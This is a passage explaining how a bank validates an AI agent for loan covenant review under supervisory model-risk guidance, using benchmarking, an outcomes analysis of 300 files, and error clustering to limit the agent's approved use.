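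| Effective challenge | An outsider's result, if the supplier didn't run the test | A validator with the standing to block the launch |

SR 26-2 accepts "benchmarking to other models" as a practical way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. Validators use the phrase to mean comparing a model's output with that of an alternative model, usually on the bank's own cases. This may be confused with ranking on a public leaderboard, which also compares models, but on questions from outside the bank.

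For outcomes analysis, the bank can reuse the 300 closed covenant files that a second analyst has already redone. If the agent gets six of them wrong, its error rate is 2%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The agencies set no pass mark, so the bank has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Knowing where the errors occur is more useful than knowing the average error rate. Suppose 60 of the 300 contracts have their own definition of EBITDA, and all six errors are among them. If errors were random, all six would be there about once in 16,000 times, so the pattern is almost certainly real. The agent made errors in 10% of the contracts with special definitions. It made none in the other 240, which by the rule of three puts its error rate there below about 1.3%.

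The validator can then approve the agent for loans that use reported EBITDA and send the rest to analysts. This is what the agencies mean when they say validation clarifies appropriate use. The published scores helped, because a validator who had seen Finance Agent's low scores for adjusting reported figures would have known to sort the files by their definition of EBITDA. But the limit on use came from the bank's files, and no published score could have supplied the 10% or the 1.3%.

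The approval should name the model version, the instructions, the connected data and the types of contract it covers. A new release from the supplier would then require another review, even if it had a higher benchmark score.
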